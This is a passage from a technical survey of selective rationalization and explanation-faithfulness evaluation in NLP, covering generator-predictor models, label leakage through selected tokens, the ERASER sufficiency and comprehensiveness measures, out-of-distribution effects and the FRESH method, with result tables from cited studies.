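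Liu and colleagues checked the effect on a trained predictor by replacing some of the tokens in human rationales with random tokens from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the tokens were genuine, adding more genuine tokens improved the accuracy and the loss only slowly. But the norm, or length, of the vector into which the predictor's encoder converts the selection kept growing, and grew faster as the share of genuine tokens neared 100%.

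The proposed explanation is that a trained weight matrix responds strongly to inputs in some directions and hardly at all to others. For example, a matrix that doubles the first number of a vector and erases the second turns (1, 0) into (2, 0), with length 2, but turns (0, 1) into a vector of length 0. If training has matched the responsive directions to useful words, those words will produce long vectors and meaningless ones will produce short vectors. The new generator therefore minimises

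−log ‖Enc(Z)‖

together with the usual penalties for long or scattered selections. The predictor learns to classify as before.

The generator's loss no longer contains the label, so training does not directly reward it for passing the label on. But a norm, like the gradient norms used in heatmaps, has no sign, so a strongly negative phrase in a positive review can also produce a long vector. And if the predictor has learned from poor selections, its encoder will respond to the wrong words.

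The F1 scores, averaged over five seeds with about 15% of the words selected, were:

| Reviews | Standard | With attacker | Norm | Norm and mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The norm did better than the standard criterion on all four datasets. On aroma, the more important gain was probably stability, because the standard deviation between seeds fell from 10.4 points to 1.1. Combining the two criteria worked best on every dataset, so the results support adding the norm to mutual information more than replacing mutual information with it.

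The table also gives reason to doubt how much the attacker helps. Its advantage over the standard model was between 0.3 and 1.8 points here, compared with 2.9 to 13.6 points in the single-seed experiments. The longer selections may explain some of the difference, but the choice of seed probably contributed to the larger gains.

### Pretrained transformers make it worse

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* that stronger networks found worse rationales, although they would be expected to find better ones. For beer aroma, the standard model's F1 fell from 44.9 with a three-layer recurrent network to 32.0 with BERT. Three newer variants lost between 12 and 18 points.

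Yuan and colleagues also counted a review as a failure if the BERT model classified it correctly from a rationale that covered at most 20% of the human one and consisted largely of punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". When these tokens had to make up at least 30% of the rationale, 47.7% of the test reviews were failures. That threshold is easy to meet because ordinary English is full of function words. With a threshold of 50%, 12.4% were failures.

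Yuan and colleagues blame the way transformers mix information between tokens, which makes the vectors within a review very similar by the last layer. They measured this by adding up the variances of all the vector dimensions, and the total was much smaller in the final layer than in earlier ones. A generator that works from the final layer then has trouble telling "pretty gross" from a comma, because both vectors contain information from much of the review.

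One solution divides a single BERT model in two, with the first seven of its twelve layers acting as the generator and the last five as the predictor. Two of the generator's layers also discard irrelevant tokens, and an additional loss compares predictions from the rationale with predictions from the full text. With 10% of the words selected, this method reached an F1 of 64.0 for aroma and 56.8 for appearance, compared with 49.1 and 39.0 for the best earlier BERT method.

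This design may weaken the main guarantee of select-then-predict models. Yuan and colleagues state that the predictor uses only the rationale. But if it receives the vectors that the first seven layers computed for the selected tokens, unselected words can still influence the prediction, because those vectors contain information from the rest of the review.

Brinner and Zarrieß openly give up that guarantee. They train a single transformer to classify the full review and, in the same pass, give every token a mask value for each class. To train the masks, they blend the unselected tokens into blank ones, run the result through the same model and check whether it still predicts the label. They also run the unselected tokens with the selected ones masked, which should no longer support the label. Neither check trains the model to classify masked text, so the model can't learn to give a full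 stop a meaning that it lacks in ordinary reviews.

On the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated with rationales, this model had a classification score of 97.5, compared with 93.0 for the two-part design and 95.5 for the three-part one. Brinner and Zarrieß also removed the highest-scoring words, from 5% to 95% of the text, and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell. The average fall was 0.85 for their model, 0.83 for sampled Shapley values, 0.48 for integrated gradients and 0.21 for the two-part design. This comparison favours their model, because they trained its masks on a very similar test. On a second dataset, of scientific abstracts, their model again did best when they removed the top words. When they kept only the top words, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the two-part design all preserved the prediction better than their model did.

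### How much the repairs have achieved

For models that do keep the exclusion guarantee, the problem is smaller than it was but not solved. The size of the improvement is uncertain because papers report different baseline scores for the standard model. With about a tenth of the words selected, its F1 on beer appearance is 56.2 in Chang and colleagues, 48.8 in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* and 23.6 in a table from Yuan and colleagues, who used the original reviews with their correlated ratings. These differences are larger than most of the gains from the repairs.

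F1 is also an indirect way to look for codes. A low score may mean that the model relies on real evidence the annotators didn't mark, and a high score doesn't rule out a code, because a sensible rationale can still contain one. For example, the generator could select "thick head" with the full stop when the label is positive, and "no head" without it when the label is negative. Both rationales would look convincing, but the predictor might be using only the full stop.

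## A common benchmark and its two measures of faithfulness

Until 2019, researchers tested rationale models on different datasets with different measures, which made their results hard to compare. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed a common benchmark, *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning). It combines seven datasets that include human rationales with a standard set of measures for plausibility and faithfulness. Its two faithfulness measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are now the most widely used. However, they can rank the same explanations differently, and both depend on the classifier's predictions on incomplete texts.

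### Seven datasets

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Share of text in human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome in a medical trial? | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative? | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 327 | 20.0% |
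| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question correct? | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Choose among five answers to a common-sense question | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 16 | 27.3% |

Most of the human rationales came from earlier projects, and many were incomplete. DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired people to mark all the evidence in some of the test texts. Two English speakers annotated 200 film reviews, medical professionals annotated 125 trial reports, spending about half an hour on each, and crowdworkers annotated 199 BoolQ articles. In a sample of 50 film reviews, the exhaustive highlights covered 19.1% of the text, compared with 7.5% for the original highlights in the validation reviews.

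Annotation rules also affect human rationales. In e-SNLI, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence if the second followed from it, and at least one word in each sentence if they contradicted each other. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the second sentence. A rationale with no words from the first sentence must therefore belong to a neutral pair, so the position of the highlights can reveal the label, much like the codes that jointly trained models learn.

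### Agreement with human rationales

ERASER has three measures of plausibility. Token F1 is the F1 score for individual tokens. The second measure compares whole passages, dividing the number of tokens that two passages share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If a person marks "thick head and lovely lacing" and the model selects "thick head and lovely", the result is 4/5, which counts as a match because it is above 0.5. Selecting only "thick head" gives 2/5 and counts as a miss, although its token F1 is still 0.57.

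The third measure is for attribution scores, which have no fixed cut-off. The software starts by keeping only the highest-scoring token, then gradually lowers the cut-off, recording precision and recall each time. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is high if the tokens that people marked rank near the top.

DeYoung and colleagues tried the 2016 generator-encoder design in two versions, one trained only on labels and one that also learned from human rationales. They compared it with a pipeline of two separately trained BERT models, the first of which learned to find human rationales. Each cell gives the classification score, then the token F1, both out of 100:

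| Dataset | 2016 design, labels only | 2016 design, human rationales | BERT pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 92.0 / 32.2 | 91.4 / 28.5 | 86.0 / 14.5 |
| FEVER | 71.8 / 0.0 | 71.9 / 23.4 | 87.7 / 81.2 |
| MultiRC | 64.8 / 0.0 | 65.5 / 45.6 | 63.3 / 41.2 |
| e-SNLI | 90.3 / 37.9 | 91.7 / 69.2 | 73.3 / 70.1 |

When trained on labels only, the 2016 design had a token F1 of zero on five of the seven datasets. Adding human rationales to the training greatly improved its word selection on some datasets but hardly changed its classification scores. The pipeline did badly on film reviews partly because it had to select whole sentences, while people had marked short phrases. Its large lead over the 2016 design on FEVER is less impressive than it looks, because the 2016 design used older word embeddings there instead of BERT.

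### Keeping the rationale and deleting it

Let p(x) be the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text x. If r is the rationale and x∖r is the text without it, then

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

Both formulas use the class predicted for the full text, even if the classifier would choose another one for the shortened text. A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the rationale alone preserves the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, because the prediction weakens without it. Measuring comprehensiveness resembles the way Zaidan and colleagues made contrast examples, but it deletes the model's own rationale instead of passages highlighted by people.

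ERASER first turns attribution scores into a rationale by keeping the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. With k = 2, the invented scores for "This movie is great. I love it." give the rationale "great" and "love".

Any single k is somewhat arbitrary, so DeYoung and colleagues also average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. For comprehensiveness, the formula is

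(1 / (B + 1)) × Σₖ [p(x) − p(x∖rₖ)]

where B is the number of cut-offs, rₖ contains the tokens above cut-off k, and the sum runs from k = 0 to B. The version for sufficiency replaces x∖rₖ with rₖ. The first results for film reviews were:

| Scores from | Area under precision-recall curve | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
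| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three methods, attention agreed most with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness. LIME did best on both faithfulness measures, even though it agreed least with people. The raw values are hard to interpret without comparing them with those for random scores. On e-SNLI, for example, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, which was worse than the 0.487 for random scores.

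Researchers have since developed several variants of these measures. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by the score of a random explanation and uses "soft" versions that perturb the input instead of deleting words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies the original measures to large language models, averaging over the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

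### The scores for "not good"

With the toy classifier's scores for "negative" in place of probabilities, the three possible rationales for a review with both words compare as follows:

| Rationale | Score with only these words | Score without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| "good" | −2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| "not", "good" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The best rationale by sufficiency is "not" and "good" together, since these are the only words the classifier uses, but the best by comprehensiveness is "not" alone. This is still true if the scores are converted to probabilities with the sigmoid function. "Not" then has a sufficiency of 0.15 and a comprehensiveness of 0.76, compared with 0 and 0.38 for the pair.

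Adding a word to a rationale can make it less comprehensive. If "not" is deleted and "good" stays, the review looks positive, so the score falls a long way. Deleting "good" as well removes that positive evidence and brings the score back up to 0. Comprehensiveness measures how far a deletion lowers the score, and the drop isn't always largest when all the relevant words are deleted.

The conflict depends on Sun measuring whether the label changes, not how far the probability moves. By that measure, "not" is a perfect rationale, because keeping it preserves the label and deleting it reverses the label.

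Averaging over lengths also removes the conflict. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) averages each measure over every length from no words to the whole text. If "not" ranks first, the toy classifier's average comprehensiveness is (0 + 4 + 2)/3 = 2 and its average sufficiency is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1. If "good" ranks first, the averages are 1 and 2, which is worse on both measures. The averaged measures compare orderings of words rather than rationales of different lengths.

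But averages of this kind depend only on the order of the words' importance scores. Gradient times input gives "not" and "good" scores of 4 and 1, while integrated gradients gives 2.5 and −0.5. Both methods rank "not" first, so they get identical results, and the measures can't show whether "good" was evidence for or against the label.

Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts these measures would use LIME or gradients when software could search for the ordering with the best scores. On short film-review texts, they searched for orderings that maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The orderings they found averaged 0.740 for comprehensiveness and 0.020 for sufficiency, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, the best existing method. In practice, one ordering can do very well on both measures.

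### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

The two measures can still conflict when the rationales have equal lengths and no word reverses another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure called infidelity. Two measures are "rank-non-equivalent" if they rank some pair of explanations of a model output in opposite orders.

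Infidelity treats attributions as predictions. If φ is the attribution vector, I is a change to the input and s is the model's score, infidelity is the average of

(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

This is the squared gap between the drop that the attributions predict and the drop that actually happens, so lower is better.

The proof uses a model with four features, which has a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12, and removing features 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. The model's score never falls when a feature is added. Three attribution vectors each yield a rationale of two features:

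| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation is best in each column. The first explanation predicts every single-feature drop exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone have a score of only 1, so their sufficiency is the worst of the three. The example shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do with real classifiers.

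Infidelity also depends on which changes to the input are tested. For "not good", if only one word is removed at a time, the occlusion scores of 4 and 1 have an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values of 2.5 and −0.5 have an infidelity of 2.25. If removing both words is added as a third equally likely change, the infidelity of the occlusion scores rises to 3, because they predict a drop of 5 when the actual drop is 2. The Shapley values predict that drop correctly, so their infidelity falls to 1.5.

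Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is the correct one in general. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a bare list of words doesn't specify what it should be accurate about. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests the first meaning, and sufficiency tests the second. The reasons for choosing between them must come from outside the measures, and can be explanatory (what kind of explanation is being given and what it should explain), institutional (what the rules require the explanation to disclose) or normative (what purpose the disclosure serves).

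Their case study is the notice in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. The notice would give an applicant whose credit use was misreported no reason to check it.

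This seems to favour measuring each factor's effect separately, but that can fail too. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither appears to have any effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports some choices, such as comparing the applicant with someone who barely qualified, but doesn't settle how to treat joint effects. Their framework is useful for finding the choices that need a defence, but it often doesn't determine which option to choose.

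### Texts the classifier has never seen

The main objection to both measures is that deleting most of a review leaves a text unlike anything in the training data. Lyu and colleagues raise one version of this objection, warning that confidence may fall just because the input is strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this version unconvincing in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the words is unambiguously what changed the prediction.

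Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, and it may not. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. Each explanation compares the classifier's output for a real word with its output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in this training. The output for the mask token depends largely on the classifier's random starting weights and training settings, so every importance score partly depends on them too. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same problem when the shortened texts are unlike the training data.

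To measure the problem, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each on two datasets. They removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and compared the accuracy. On sentiment classification, replacing token embeddings with zeros left BERT up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate than using mask tokens. Cutting the tokens out left RoBERTa up to 4.72 points less accurate than hiding them from the network's attention. Since each method removed the same words, the importance of those words can't explain these differences.

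The remedy, which Hase and colleagues call Counterfactual Training, is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the way tokens were removed made almost no difference.

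Faithfulness scores often got worse with this training. For example, LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 52.0 to 36.3 out of 100. Hase and colleagues warn against reading this as a disadvantage, since a standard classifier scores higher partly because unfamiliar texts easily push it towards complete confidence.

Retraining the classifiers could even reverse the ranking of two methods. Anchors searches for words that almost always preserve the prediction. On SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset behind e-SNLI, it had better sufficiency than LIME with standard classifiers (11.9 compared with 20.0, where lower is better) but worse sufficiency with the retrained ones (31.0 compared with 27.1). The first ranking may still be right for the standard classifiers, because the retrained classifiers are different models and may have different best explanations.

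The remedy's main limitation is that it can't show whether an explanation of an existing, ordinarily trained classifier is faithful. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, accept this limitation and propose building classifiers to be testable from the start. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask between 0% and 100% of the tokens in the other half. A statistical test then checks for signs that the masked texts are out of distribution for the network, although passing it can't prove that they are in distribution.

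To test an explanation, Madsen and colleagues mask the most important tokens, recalculate the importance scores for the remaining tokens, and repeat until all tokens are masked. The explanation counts as faithful only if the model's performance falls further than with random masking. Recalculating matters when a review contains both "great" and "love", because one word may become important only after the other is masked.

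An older alternative is to remove the important words from the dataset and train a new classifier on what remains. Madsen and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, tests a different classifier from the one in use, and can leak the label. The leak resembles the full-stop code, because if an explanation method removes different kinds of words from positive and negative reviews, the new classifier can use the gaps as a clue to the label.

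*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs with such changes. By this definition, attribution scores computed by deleting parts of the input are not faithful for an ordinary classifier, however well they predict its behaviour, because it was not trained on inputs with deletions.

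### Comparing explanations or comparing classifiers

A more lenient reply to the objection is that the scores can still be used to compare explanations of one classifier, but not to compare different classifiers. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) reach this conclusion in *Robust Infidelity* with a related measure, which masks important tokens until the label changes. The fewer tokens this takes, the higher the score.

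On Wikipedia comments labelled by people as toxic or harmless, BERT and RoBERTa classified almost equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but their faithfulness scores were 30.4 and 11.8. RoBERTa kept its original label throughout the masking for 86% of the comments, and BERT for 9%. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment should rarely make it toxic. RoBERTa's low score may therefore reflect sensible behaviour rather than worse explanations.

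Masking more words does not always lower the classifier's confidence. One classifier gave the film-review fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking the three most important words, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", lowered this to 71.7%, but also masking "The" and "and", which left only "words", raised it to 94.8%. The classifier's default for a nearly empty text happened to match its original label for the fragment, which would make any explanation look weak.

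Hase and colleagues' results suggest some caution even when comparing explanation methods on a single classifier, since unfamiliar inputs might favour one method over another. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, doubt that making the inputs familiar would be enough. They built a system that greatly improved the scores by behaving differently on full and shortened texts, without changing the classifier's predictions or explanations for ordinary texts. It raised the average comprehensiveness of random highlights on film reviews from 0.01 to 0.65. The system relies on shortened texts being recognisable, and training on such texts would make this harder to exploit. But Hsia and colleagues also point out that removing a flaw from a measure does not show that the measure captures anything useful.

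### What a sufficiency score depends on

Sufficiency is the probability the model gives a label from the full text minus the probability it gives from the rationale alone. Suppose "great" alone gives a 90% probability of "positive". In an otherwise favourable review, the full text might give 95%, for a sufficiency of 0.05. In a review with several complaints, the full text might give 60%, for a sufficiency of −0.30. The word alone supports the label equally well in both cases, so the two scores differ only because of the surrounding text.

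In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) therefore propose calling the score "contextual impact". They used six datasets and four language models to test whether it measures how informative a human rationale is. If it did, rationales with low scores should be easier for a model to identify and more helpful in training.

They found no clear relation between the score and how well models could learn to pick out the rationale tokens. For BERT, training on rationales tended to help more on datasets with lower scores, but with six datasets the correlation of −0.49 could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.33).

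For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues found the opposite of what they expected. In tasks where training with rationales had helped, they compared the 10% of texts with the highest contextual impact to the 10% with the lowest. The trained models were correct more often on the high-impact texts, by 75 percentage points for GPT-Neo, 62 for BERT, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

The surprising link between scores and accuracy may be partly arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues calculate the score for the correct label, whereas ERASER uses the predicted one. Their score can be 0.9 only if the full text gives the correct label a probability of at least 90%, so the original model was right. It can be −0.9 only if that probability is at most 10%, so the model was wrong. High scores would therefore go with correct predictions even if the rationales were chosen at random. The study still gives good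 reason not to treat a low score as proof of a strong rationale, but the link with accuracy is weaker evidence about context than it seems.

### When the predictor has only the rationale

DeYoung and colleagues do not report sufficiency or comprehensiveness scores for select-then-predict models. They regard these models as faithful by construction, provided that the generator and the predictor are separate. Yuan and colleagues divide a single BERT model in two, so their model may not meet this condition.

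Applying the formulas anyway gives results with a different meaning. For a post-hoc explanation, p(r) is what the classifier would predict if it had only the rationale, whereas for a select-then-predict model it is the actual prediction. If p(x) also stands for the model's actual output, sufficiency is always 0, whether the rationale is "thick head" or a full stop. Calculating p(x) by giving the predictor the full review would produce a different sufficiency score, but the predictor learned from short selections, so the full review, rather than the rationale, would be the unfamiliar input.

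Comprehensiveness has a similar problem. The predictor could receive the leftover words, but it was not trained to classify those either. Alternatively, the whole model could run again on the shortened review, with the generator selecting a new rationale. If the review praises the beer's colour twice, the generator may select the second passage, and the prediction will hardly change. Comprehensiveness would then be low because the review contained spare evidence, even though the original prediction used only the first passage.

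Neither score can detect a label code reliably. A measure called EVAL-X is meant to detect one with a separate evaluator, which is trained on randomly masked texts and then predicts the label from the rationale. A full stop should be useless to this evaluator, because random masks leave full stops in both positive and negative reviews. But Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the label that still got the best possible scores on EVAL-X.

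## Rationales made from attribution scores or from an existing classifier

Training a generator and a predictor together is unstable, and it can reward the generator for encoding the label in its choice of words. Some methods therefore start from an ordinary classifier trained on full texts. FRESH uses that classifier's attribution scores to shorten every text, then trains a second classifier on the shortened texts, which is the one its rationales explain. MaRC doesn't train a new classifier. It explains the original one by searching for a mask that preserves its prediction.

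### A second classifier for the top-scoring words

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, introduced FRESH, which works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on full texts and give every word an attribution score.
2. Cut each text down to a rationale of fixed length. This is either the k highest-scoring words or the unbroken passage of k words with the highest total score.
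3. Train a second classifier on the rationales and their labels. It never receives any other text.

The choice in step 2 can change the rationale. Suppose the words in the invented review "Dull plot but great music" have scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. If k is 2, the highest-scoring words are "dull" and "great", but the highest-scoring two-word passage is "dull plot".

Jain and colleagues tried two kinds of scores, gradients and attention weights. Attention weights determine how a transformer layer mixes information from different tokens. Jain and colleagues used the weights that BERT gives each word when it builds the vector it classifies from. These weights are questionable as an explanation of the first classifier, because the vectors they apply to already contain information from the rest of the text. FRESH can still use them because it needs the scores only to choose words.

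The selection step needs no sampling and no penalties to tune. Jain and colleagues also trained a separate network to imitate the selections, which didn't improve accuracy by itself. Training this network on human rationales too helped a little on medical abstracts but not on reading-comprehension questions.

### How much accuracy the missing words cost

The experiments covered five tasks: predicting the sentiment of single sentences (SST), the topic of news articles (AGNews), the outcome of medical trials from their abstracts (Evidence Inference), the sentiment of film reviews, and the correctness of answers about a passage (MultiRC). The table gives macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, out of 100. All the shortened texts consist of the highest-scoring words.

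| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Share kept | Full text | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients | 2016 design | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 20% | 90 | 81 | 68 | 74 | 59 |
| AGNews | 30 | 20% | 94 | 91 | 86 | 92 | 72 |
| Evidence Inference | 349 | 10% | 73 | 66 | 62 | 47 | 50 |
| Film reviews | 728 | 30% | 95 | 94 | 93 | 87 | – |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | 68 | 63 | 66 | 64 | 44 |

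With attention scores, FRESH lost between 1 and 9 points compared with the full text. The loss was largest on SST, where a fifth of a typical sentence is only three words, and smallest on film reviews, where the rationale still has more than 200 words. The study didn't include a classifier trained on randomly chosen words, so it's unclear how much of the film-review result is due to good selection.

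FRESH did much better than the 2016 design on three datasets and about equally well on the other two. Its clearest advantage was stability. Over five runs on SST, the 2016 design scored 84 at best and 47 at worst, while FRESH with attention stayed between 80 and 82.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the jointly trained models, so the HardKuma column is weak evidence against HardKuma. These models often selected the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut their rationales to the required length at test time. The models' predictors then had to classify selections unlike those they were trained on. Jain and colleagues also trained only the top two layers of each transformer, which they say may have hurt methods like HardKuma that set embeddings to zero.

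### Faithful to which classifier?

The second classifier is "faithful by construction" because it has the same exclusion guarantee as any select-then-predict model. Jain and colleagues state that the attribution scores need not be faithful to the first classifier. Replacing the scores with random numbers would preserve the guarantee, although accuracy would probably fall.

The toy classifier for "not good" shows how much the two explanations can differ. If FRESH keeps one word, that word is "not", because every attribution method in the earlier comparison except one version of relevance propagation ranked it first. "Not" is then the second classifier's entire input, but it doesn't fully explain the first classifier's score, which is 2 with both words and 1 with "not" alone. If FRESH also kept only "not" from "not bad", the second classifier couldn't distinguish the two phrases.

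The two classifiers can also give different labels. On SST, the score fell from 90 to 81, and the classes are about equally common, so the classifiers must disagree on roughly 9% of the sentences or more. For those sentences, the rationale supports a decision that the original classifier didn't make. A developer can't use FRESH to explain a classifier already in use and would have to replace it.

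Separate training removes the feedback that produces label codes, because the first classifier isn't rewarded for making the second one's job easier. A code could still arise by accident, since the scores come from a network that has processed the whole text. If commas happened to score higher in negative reviews, the second classifier could learn to treat a selected comma as a sign of a negative label. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't explain why it selected a rationale or how the second classifier uses it.

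### When the reviews are about something else

A selector trained on one kind of text may choose badly on another. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested this with six review datasets in two groups. The first group had SST, full film reviews from IMDB, and Yelp reviews; the second had Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other two in its group, for a total of 12 pairs of training and test datasets.

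HardKuma used small recurrent networks and FRESH used BERT, so each needs its own full-text baseline. FRESH here uses scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. The macro F1 scores for the first group were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Full-text recurrent network | HardKuma | Full-text BERT | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | IMDB | 71.9 | 65.7 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
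| SST | Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDB | SST | 77.5 | 73.6 | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp | SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

Chrysostomou and Aletras found no significant difference between HardKuma and its full-text baseline in 9 of the 12 combinations, but this is weak evidence that the two perform equally well. From SST to IMDB, HardKuma scored 6.2 points lower, but its standard deviation over five runs was 15.1, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference. From IMDB to Yelp, both recurrent networks scored below 50, the score expected from random guessing.

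FRESH matched its full-text baseline in 5 of the 12 combinations, and only with scaled attention or DeepLift, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input. Averaged over all 12, FRESH with scaled attention lost 5.4 points and HardKuma lost 2.2. FRESH still scored higher than HardKuma in 11 of the 12. Chrysostomou and Aletras write that FRESH did better in all cases, but it did not from Yelp to SST. They attribute its overall advantage to BERT.

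FRESH's results varied widely with the attribution scores it used. Trained on SST and tested on IMDB, it scored 81.8 with scaled attention, 64.0 with DeepLift and 52.6 with plain attention. The figures for integrated gradients need caution, because several repeat another method's mean and standard deviation exactly. One of these repeated figures is the 82.5 on IMDB that Chrysostomou and Aletras cite as evidence that integrated gradients works better with unbroken passages.

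One example suggests why rationales from the classifier trained on Yelp worked poorly on SST. In "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", both classifiers trained on film reviews gave most weight to "funny", while the one trained on Yelp gave most weight to "behavior". A rationale limited to a fifth of this sentence contains only one or two words. If it contains only "behavior", even a perfect second classifier has little information about the sentiment.

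HardKuma sets its own rationale length, and the length it learned in training carried over to new texts. It kept 57% of the words in SST when trained on SST, but only 14% when trained on Yelp. The Yelp-trained model selected about 11 tokens per review on both Yelp and IMDB, even though the IMDB reviews were much longer.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also scored ordinary post-hoc explanations and found that many seemed more faithful on unfamiliar texts. For a classifier trained on Yelp, the comprehensiveness of DeepLift rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. But random highlights also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, because the classifier was easier to disturb on those texts. They recommend always reporting the random score and trusting a method only if it does better.

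High faithfulness scores also did not show which attribution method was best for FRESH. Only four of the correlations between these scores and FRESH's accuracy were significant. However, each correlation was calculated from only a handful of methods, so although this is a reason not to rely on the scores, it is weaker evidence that they are unrelated to accuracy.

### Sentences from death investigation reports

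Whole sentences preserve more context than scattered words, but they don't eliminate the loss of accuracy. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), for example, in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, used 9,263 reports from one jurisdiction to predict whether a death was an overdose. Investigators' reports from the scene are usually available within days, while confirming an overdose death in the United States can take months.

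The selection doesn't come from attribution scores. Experts defined 18 signs, such as an earlier overdose or powder found at the scene. Three large language models marked the sentences that gave evidence of each sign, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A much smaller model then learned to find such sentences, and a separate language model made the prediction. Gupta and colleagues tried several models for this last step, with the following macro F1 scores:

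| Input | Llama-3.1 | Qwen3 | Clinical ModernBERT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.811 | 0.766 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Extracted sentences only | 0.778 | 0.765 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the results from extracted sentences alone as significantly worse than the others. That fits three of the models, which lost 3 to 7 points compared with the full report, but Qwen3 lost only 0.1. One likely reason for the losses is that all 18 signs concern drugs, so the selection can leave out evidence of another cause of death, such as heart disease.

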